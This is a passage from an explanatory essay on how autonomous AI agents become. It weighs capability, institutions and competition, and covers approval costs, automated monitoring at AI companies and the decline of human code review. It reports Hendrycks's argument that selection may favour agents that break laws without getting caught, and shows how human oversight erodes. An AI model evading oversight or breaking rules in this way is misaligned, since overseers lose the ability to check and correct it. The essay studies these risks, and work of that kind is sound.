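Feng and colleagues propose a less drastic way to limit autonomy. An outside body would give each agent a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. This body could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

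To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest using their method, which gives an agent more and more help until it passes. The helper could be a person or another AI system, and would log its own actions. Testing every level could take five rounds, so testers might start at the level they expect and move up or down.

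This method seems better suited to measuring how much help an agent needs than to proving that it will never proceed without help. An outside body can more easily inspect a checkpoint that the harness enforces than verify that a model will always ask when it should. If an agent asked correctly in 300 out of 300 test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, even if the tests resembled its normal work.

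A certificate would apply only to the model, prompts, tools and environment that the outside body tested. A developer who added a tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, though small changes might get a quicker review. *Soei* (2026) proposes a more automatic system for coding agents, in which an agent earns a level of autonomy for each class of task by performing well enough on set measures, and loses it if its performance on them gets worse. An upgrade to a new model could trigger a demotion, so an agent could become more capable overall and still lose autonomy on a task where its results had become less reliable.

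### Capability as a ceiling

One objection to the design view is that developers can't usefully choose a level of autonomy that their agent can't handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Their framework for the oil company ExxonMobil grades an agent's capability to set the highest level the company may allow, then uses a risk assessment to determine the level it does allow.

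Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below that ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They judge that it could do this without supervision of each step, but a person approves its consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The program also limits how many times the agent can repeat its loop. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil lets it only give advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't reverse a wrong choice of equipment once they have installed it in a well.

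So capability does not settle how much autonomy an organisation grants, at least in these two cases, though the company's own staff did the grading. But some of the reasons for these choices would matter less if the technology improved. Zheng and colleagues expect parts of the advisory system to move up a level as automatic checks get better. In Safin and Balta's document system, the designers considered having a person approve every email, but left this step out of the final version because the classifier had become accurate enough. They chose how many errors to tolerate, and the level of autonomy then followed from capability.

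Lower levels of autonomy can require capability too. An agent at the observer level never has to decide when to ask, but at the consultant level it has to ask good questions at the right time, and the models Trinh and colleagues tested did this badly. A developer with a weak model might do better to automate a simple job fully than to build an agent that interrupts for the wrong reasons. Better models therefore give developers more usable levels to choose from, including some in the middle. Proponents of the capability view still have to explain why developers would keep choosing the highest.

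### Who makes the choice

Developers also don't always decide how autonomous an agent is. Many companies sell tools that business customers use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found that customers typically worked closely with the software while designing an agent, at level 1 or 2, but that the agent often ran at levels 3 to 5 once in use. In the product from HubSpot, a business software company, actions require approval by default. Customers can change this, and agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval. The developers of seven of the 30 products also publish the code of their agent framework or harness, so a skilled user could remove a checkpoint.

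A defender of the design view can reply that the developer still decides which settings exist and which is the default. A customer who turns off approvals is also making a choice, and doesn't make the agent more capable by doing so. This is a good reply to the capability view, but it means "developers choose" is too simple, because customers choose too. Their choices also make certificates harder to write. A certificate for a product like HubSpot's would have to cover either the most autonomous agent a customer could build with it or each customer's agent separately.

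Even the difference between two levels of autonomy can depend on what the user does. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent at level 4 needs only a simple approval to start earning money on its own, it may be about as risky as one at level 5. Requiring approval limits an agent's autonomy only if the user considers the requests and sometimes refuses.

### Whether developers will choose less autonomy

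One could also accept everything Feng and colleagues say about design and still expect agents to become fully autonomous, because developers may prefer to build them that way. All five browser agents in the Index were at level 4 or 5. Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous, worked without further approval after the user's request and gave the user little chance to intervene before it finished. The Index can't show how common less autonomous agents are, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that reached at least level 2. But it shows that some companies were already choosing the top of the scale in 2025.

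Trinh and colleagues point out that most tests of agents provide complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that asks for it, so a developer who wants a high score has little reason to teach an agent to ask. Autonomy certificates would not change this much unless customers or regulators demanded them. Feng and colleagues mainly expect the certificates to help with assessing risks and combining agents, and a developer whose product sells because it works alone may not want it certified as an agent that must consult its user.

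Other developers have reasons to choose lower levels. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lower three of their five levels, where people either do the work themselves or supervise it. ExxonMobil would have to answer for corrupted data or a badly equipped well, and it had a process for reviewing the risks of its AI projects before agents arrived. A company that sells a browser agent to the public may face much less pressure of this kind. Feng and colleagues don't predict which level developers will choose, but the choice probably depends more on who suffers the consequences of an agent's mistakes than on the software.

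## The view that organisations and institutions set the pace

On the institutional view, most delegation to AI agents depends on arrangements such as ExxonMobil's process for reviewing the risks of its AI projects. A developer can sell an agent that runs unattended, but a hospital or bank must decide whether to use it that way, and the jobs, procedures and rules that shape its decision change slowly.

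The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as rivals since.

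### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and raises capability. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion follows as more of them do. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a talk at the World Bank, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, using programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually bring software tailored closely to each person.

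Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David's work on electrification. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

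For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had information that would come too late to be useful in practice.

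Counting users instead of hours can also make adoption in ordinary work look faster than it is. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate predates most of today's agents, so it supports this general point better than any claim about current use.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI's power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, has to increase too. For example, a model may know how to transfer money but have no access to a bank account.

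The usual worry about superintelligence is that rising capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who hold this worry tend to doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing capable systems from gaining that power, by limiting what they can access and change.

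Some proponents of this view don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that this would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, access to only the data and tools that a task requires, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. An agent under such controls could work alone for long periods. The institutional view is therefore compatible with agents exercising a great deal of autonomy, as long as people set the limits and can change them.

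Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend those limits in steps. An AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

This is close to the third premise of the capability view, that people hand over work once an agent no longer needs help. The two views differ partly on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor think each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to gather its own evidence through use, and that serious errors limit how fast it can do so. If the views differed only on timing, institutions would only delay full autonomy. To show that institutions also affect how much autonomy agents eventually have, Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason for people to stay in control after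 the evidence has been gathered.

### Technological determinism

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) rejects technological determinism. Citing Allan Dafoe's work, it describes the strong form as the idea that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. Determinists are right to pay attention to hard constraints, such as the energy a system needs. Their main mistake, according to the paper, is to understate how much institutions and interests shape the technology in turn.

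In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They describe a long chain of causes between a gain in capability and its effect on society, which gives individuals, organisations and governments many points at which to act. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

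Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say it got the direction of most social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record can't settle the question, but it is what we would expect if social effects didn't follow directly from capability.

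Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that many readers see the thesis as almost tautological, which makes it hard to test. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They give a better test in the original essay, where they treat the speed at which people adopt AI for consequential tasks as a key measure. If people rapidly handed such tasks over to AI, that would count against the forecast.

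*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that stand in the way. Technological determinists take the potential seriously but give the bottlenecks little weight. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the growth of capability.

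*AI 2027* fits only part of this description, because its team doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable. In July 2026, the team proposed an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It wants governments to act before superintelligent systems exist, because it expects most means of control to fail against them.

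### What an organisation has to decide

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers, and the model reads invoices and operates the accounting software without mistakes. The company still has to decide which manager may let the agent spend its money, how much, and from which accounts. Many companies don't let the employee who adds a supplier approve payments to it. A company with that rule has to decide whether two agents running on the same model count as two people under it.

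Someone must also be accountable for an agent's errors. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons why doctors won't simply hand their decisions to ChatGPT. A doctor who could be sued for following bad advice has a reason to keep the final decision, even if the advice is usually better than their own opinion. Greater accuracy would make the doctor more willing to rely on the agent, but it wouldn't change who is liable.

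Records are a more practical obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. A clerk may know that one supplier always sends the same invoice twice, but an agent can't allow for this until somebody tells it or it learns by making a mistake. Privacy concerns can also stop a company from sharing records with the AI company that runs the model. The company also needs a log of what the agent does, or nobody can audit its work.

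Finally, the company has to divide the work, either by giving the agent the clerk's old tasks and changing nothing else, or by redesigning the whole process of buying and paying. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* describes this choice, summarising a November 2025 report by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that drew on a survey of more than 2,000 people worldwide. Many early users added agents to existing processes because it was faster and cheaper. The report's researchers expect larger gains from redesigning work around teams of people and agents, much as factory owners gained most from electricity after changing the layout of their factories.

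More than a third of the companies in the survey were already deploying agents, and another 44% planned to. Many had not first settled questions of governance and accountability. The researchers say that too much supervision cancels the benefits of autonomy, while too little exposes the company to legal and operational risks. They recommend rules for when an agent may act alone and when a person must step in, with managers adjusting the rules as they learn how well the agent performs.

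BCG has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells advice on AI. Three of the report's five authors work there, and one of them helps lead its North American AI business. The headline figure counts a company with one small trial the same as one that has handed agents a whole department. The survey is therefore better evidence that managers face these decisions than of how much autonomy they have granted. It also shows a weakness in the institutional view, because organisations that deploy agents before deciding who is accountable are not restraining them very effectively.

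### Controlling AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control partly for economic reasons. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, whereas factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Other people would specify what AI systems should do, which is harder than it sounds, as outsourced software development shows.

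Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, with help from regulation, to bring about most of this control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. In their view, companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, but the added risk will restrain them.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, asks why AI couldn't manage other AIs too. A developer could pay people to be recorded managing AIs, then train a model on the recordings. This objection is a serious problem for the forecast about jobs. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode already does some of the supervision that programmers used to do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own methods of control include AI judges and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

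Automated monitoring is a smaller problem for the claim that people will remain in charge. A company could automate nearly all of its monitoring and still have a few people set the goals, limits and budget. Its agents would then have far more autonomy than today's, and far fewer people would work on controlling them than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Cautious adopters and aggressive ones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to other systems and train its doctors, but doctors could start using ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used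 ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that it fits into existing work as easily as an assistant would, without anyone having to rebuild a factory first.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature at once, but diffusion depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

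One of their examples supports their view less than it seems to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This happened because OpenAI had changed the product, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default, and not because users had slowly learned new habits. A developer can remove this kind of barrier in a day, but not a hospital's liability or a company's rules on payments.

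Most of the figures on both sides also measure use, not autonomy. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems hasn't let it decide anything. If 76% of doctors do this, AI has spread quickly as an adviser, but that is little evidence of whether hospitals will let an agent prescribe drugs on its own.

The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up its own adoption. It thinks AI could give companies intellectual and bureaucratic help with harder cases, such as retrofitting factories, and that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Even without superintelligence, an agent might be able to write the software that connects it to an old database, or search years of emails for rules that nobody formally documented.

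Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology has already made efficient, while the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or from getting many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Their reply is strong where an agent's proposals need approval from a regulator or several departments, but weaker for a small software firm, whose owner can give an agent more autonomy right away.

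### Adoption inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project's argument rests mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and doesn't require most of the economy to adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model without waiting for customers. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. That is very fast adoption, but the share of code an agent writes doesn't show who chose what to build or who checked the code.

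Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, would not lead to superintelligence, because the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems would remain. A speaker on *The AI Trilemma*, a July 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly said that even the best model still has to get from a laboratory's server into an army, a government or a company, and that this involves a lot of friction.

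This answers the claim that self-improvement would transform society at once. It doesn't fully answer the narrower worry that an AI company might let its agents direct its research, because few people outside the company would have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, cooperate and operate autonomously at least as well as the best people. Until such systems exist, both sides expected AI to be a normal technology, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they become convinced that it is reliable. If someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed.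 Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it alone, because they think it would have to learn from real-world feedback, which takes time.

Both sides also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as technology companies. The *AI 2027* side added that handing over important decisions might make sense later, if developers could rigorously show that the AI was safe.

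During 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor gave self-improvement more attention. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents produced.

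Kapoor and colleagues also want to change institutions, not just rely on them to slow things down. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of that testing, and whether regulators could work differently. Such reforms would ease some of the bottlenecks behind the original forecast of slow change, so organisations would have less time to learn what they can safely delegate.

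## The view that competition takes the choice away

The central claim of the competition view is that an organisation can keep people in charge of its agents only as long as it can stay competitive while doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence bit by bit, cites a similar argument from Allan Dafoe's work on technological determinism. Dafoe argues that anyone is free to make an uncompetitive choice for a while, but economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale.

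If the claim is right, it explains why people would keep giving agents more autonomy as capability grows, which the capability view alone did not explain.

### Tools and agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very capable AI could remain a tool. For example, Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Designers can separate working out an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected people to get most of the benefits of powerful AI without letting it act.

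Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why this arrangement wouldn't last. One is economic. People would rather be driven to their destination than told how to drive there, and having a person carry out each suggestion slows everything down. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but players later mainly picked between moves the program suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly winning because of their opponents' human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

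Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think. It can also choose to only answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when acting is unhelpful.

This second argument only partly fits today's language models. They learn much of what they know by predicting human-written text, without acting in the world, although developers then train them further by trial and error. The argument also matters less for autonomy than the economic one, because a company can train a model to act and still make it ask for permission. The economic argument is about whether companies will keep requiring that permission. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but thinks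 the pressure to adopt them will remain.

### When approvals become the bottleneck

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps take up a growing share of the time. If a human check accounts for half of a trading system's reaction time, even infinitely fast software would only double the system's speed.

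Suppose an agent works on a job for 90 minutes and spends another 10 waiting for approvals. The table shows what happens if the agent gets faster and the approvals don't.

| Speed of agent | Agent's work | Approvals | Approvals' share of total | Speed-up from dropping approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 min | 10 min | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 9 min | 10 min | about 53% | 2.1 times |
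| 100 times faster | 0.9 min | 10 min | about 92% | 12 times |

At first, a rival that never asks for approval finishes only slightly sooner than the careful company. Once both companies' agents are ten times faster, the rival takes 9 minutes and the careful company takes 19. The approvals are as useful as before, but they now more than halve the careful company's speed.

In the example, one person handles one job at a time. If the person instead supervises several agents, or the agent moves on to other work while it waits, the delay matters less and the main drawback is the time the person has to spend.

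*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI companies that use agents for their own research. It quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The sessions must spend some of that time waiting for new instructions rather than approvals, and an idle session costs far less than an idle employee. The figure therefore gives an idea of how much faster the work could go, but it doesn't measure what approvals cost.

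Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to hand over their AI research completely to AI, because an early lead could become permanent. By their account, companies have already handed over most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. But people still set the overall direction of research and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

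Amdahl's law helps explain this difference. Deciding whether to release a model takes little time compared with the months spent developing it, so a company loses little time by leaving the decision to people. If agents shortened those months to days, the same decision would cause a serious delay.

### Selection among agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition could remove human control even if nobody ever decides to give it up. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions under which natural selection operates on anything, living or not:

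1. Individuals vary.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents meet all three. Companies build different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever sell best.

Hendrycks describes how oversight might disappear. People check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones. For example, a company may give its agent detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants. If the results are good for a year, it may just ask for a new campaign, and later give the agent a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to loosen their control lose out to competitors that do.

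Hendrycks also expects selection to favour agents with weaker constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes do better. He calls the traits that spread this way "selfish", meaning that they help an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything.

The three conditions guarantee that some agents will spread faster than others, but whether the least supervised ones do depends on what buyers and laws reward. In aviation, which Hendrycks recommends as a model for regulating AI, a regulator has to approve a new aircraft before it enters service, so an unsafe design can't spread however cheap it is. Recklessness can also hurt a firm in competition. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before people could work out what had gone wrong and intervene. Hendrycks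 concludes that the open question is how intense the pressure will be, and expects it to be greater if AI adapts quickly, if many different agents exist, or if companies or countries compete fiercely.

### From companies to states

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to society as a whole. They think companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage once AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and supplies. Companies would also stop training people for work they expected to automate, which would make it harder to go back to relying on people.

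Kulveit and colleagues think governments, which could require oversight, would be under pressure too. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI instead of from its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. A country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that uses AI.

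Hendrycks gives a wartime example of this last problem. Commanders believe giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does so. They may accept the risk even if losing control could be worse than losing the war. The argument is more convincing for states at war than for companies, because no court can hold the winner liable for the risks it took. But it depends on the commanders' estimates. If autonomous weapons were unreliable enough to lose battles, competition would favour the side that kept people in control.

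Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. They still believe intervention is possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the disadvantage of requiring approvals would stop growing, and so would the pressure to drop them.

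### What an approval is worth

A company deciding whether to keep an approval step weighs the losses it prevents as well as the time it takes. Suppose each approval costs the company $5 in staff time and delay, and there is a 0.1% chance that the reviewer will catch an error that would have cost $10,000. On average, each approval prevents $10 in losses, which is more than it costs, so the company keeps the step.

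| | Chance of an error the reviewer would catch | Loss to the company | Average loss prevented | Decision at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 | Keep approval |
| More capable agent | 0.02% | $10,000 | $2 | Drop approval |
| More capable agent, greater liability | 0.02% | $50,000 | $10 | Keep approval |

In general, an approval is worth keeping if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error that the reviewer would catch, L is the loss that the company would suffer, and c is the cost of the approval. Greater capability lowers p. Liability rules raise L, by making the company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on its customers or on strangers. Competition raises c, because a delay costs more when a rival is faster. The capability view and the institutional view therefore describe different terms of the same decision, and a company could drop its approvals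 or restore them without its agent changing at all.

Higher liability doesn't settle the matter permanently. With a loss of $50,000, the company would drop the approval again once p fell below 0.01%.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive a general version of this rule and apply it to each action separately, so that a person reviews a payment but not a search. When they tested such selective controls on records of 1,000 coding tasks, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. The records were real, but the researchers assigned the losses by fixed rules. Still, the result suggests that a company under pressure to go faster can require human approval for some actions rather than for all or none.

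### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

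The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in length, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with developers whose AI use had not changed as a control. They attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

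Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by having software review the pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

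Towards the end, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, as the first calculation predicts. The company had made one step much faster, so the human step after it became the bottleneck.

However, the study doesn't show that competition forced the company to act this way. An executive chose the target, which counted merged changes but didn't measure how carefully anyone had checked them. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well, and deciding in advance which changes can skip it. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI tools and set no limit on spending for them.

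The loss of human review caused no obvious damage, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, in which case dropping them was sensible. But He and colleagues warn that their measures are coarse and short-term and would miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems, so they can't rule out that quality suffered.

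Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than other people's before the fall.

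Handing review to AI also doesn't necessarily relieve the people who remain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of coping with more code. Of the developers surveyed, 89% still did a kind of review themselves by checking whether the AI's comments were valid.

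### How many errors reviewers catch

An approval can prevent a loss only if the reviewer notices the error, so the p in the formula is the chance that the agent makes an error multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it.

The share of errors that a reviewer catches can be low. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. If a reviewer catches 12% of errors, a $5 approval that guards against a $10,000 loss pays for itself only if the agent makes an error more than about once in 240 actions.

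That comparison is a little unfair to the person, because the agents caught many errors and left fewer to find. The person also often spotted problems that required scientific judgment, such as results that made no physical sense, while the agents tended to find faults in code and logs. A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having if those errors are the most serious ones.

Better software for reviewers may help less than hoped. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the formula, it lowered c and left p about the same. Lowering c is useful because a quicker approval is easier to keep, but the extra confidence could do harm.

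Two of the researchers who argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025 think reviewers also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research showing that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they lose skills they no longer practise. Reviewers also get approval fatigue. If this is right, a more capable agent lowers p in two ways, because it makes fewer errors and its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. A company could then find that its approvals were no longer worth the money partly because it had let its reviewers' skills decline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the work itself. These measures cost money, so a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to skip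 them.

AI reviewers miss errors too. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked short financial briefs against company accounts. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the planted errors. But an AI reviewer can replace a person even if it catches fewer errors. If it goes first and removes two thirds of the errors that the person would have caught, the person's approval in the original example prevents an average loss of $3.33 instead of $10, so it is no longer worth $5.

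### Who rewards restraint

Customers have a reason to pay for supervision when an agent's errors would hurt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. A seller that can prove it supervises its agents well might win their business. But a customer who can't see how carefully a seller checks its agents has little reason to pay extra, so the cheaper seller wins. People who aren't customers, such as someone whose data an agent leaks, can't reward the careful seller either.

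Insurers could in principle do the checking for them. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, expects insurers to link premiums to specific safety practices, as they have tried to do with cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from agents is currently covered by policies written for other purposes, which don't price it. A company with such a policy gets no discount for approvals and may have less reason to keep them. If the insurer pays everything above the first $1,000 of a loss, the approval in the original example saves the company only $1.

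Insurers are starting to exclude losses caused by AI, which leaves the company to bear the full cost and makes approvals more attractive. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mix of explicit cover, cover by default and exclusion.

Explicit insurance cover could lead businesses to give agents more autonomy or less. Many of Trout's co-authors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in insuring AI, and they hope insurance will give businesses the confidence to use agents more. Xu and colleagues also want insurance to replace human review where review costs more than it saves. A discount for human approvals would depend on whether they reduce claims, and *Operational Agency* notes that insurers have struggled to establish which controls work even against cyberattacks.

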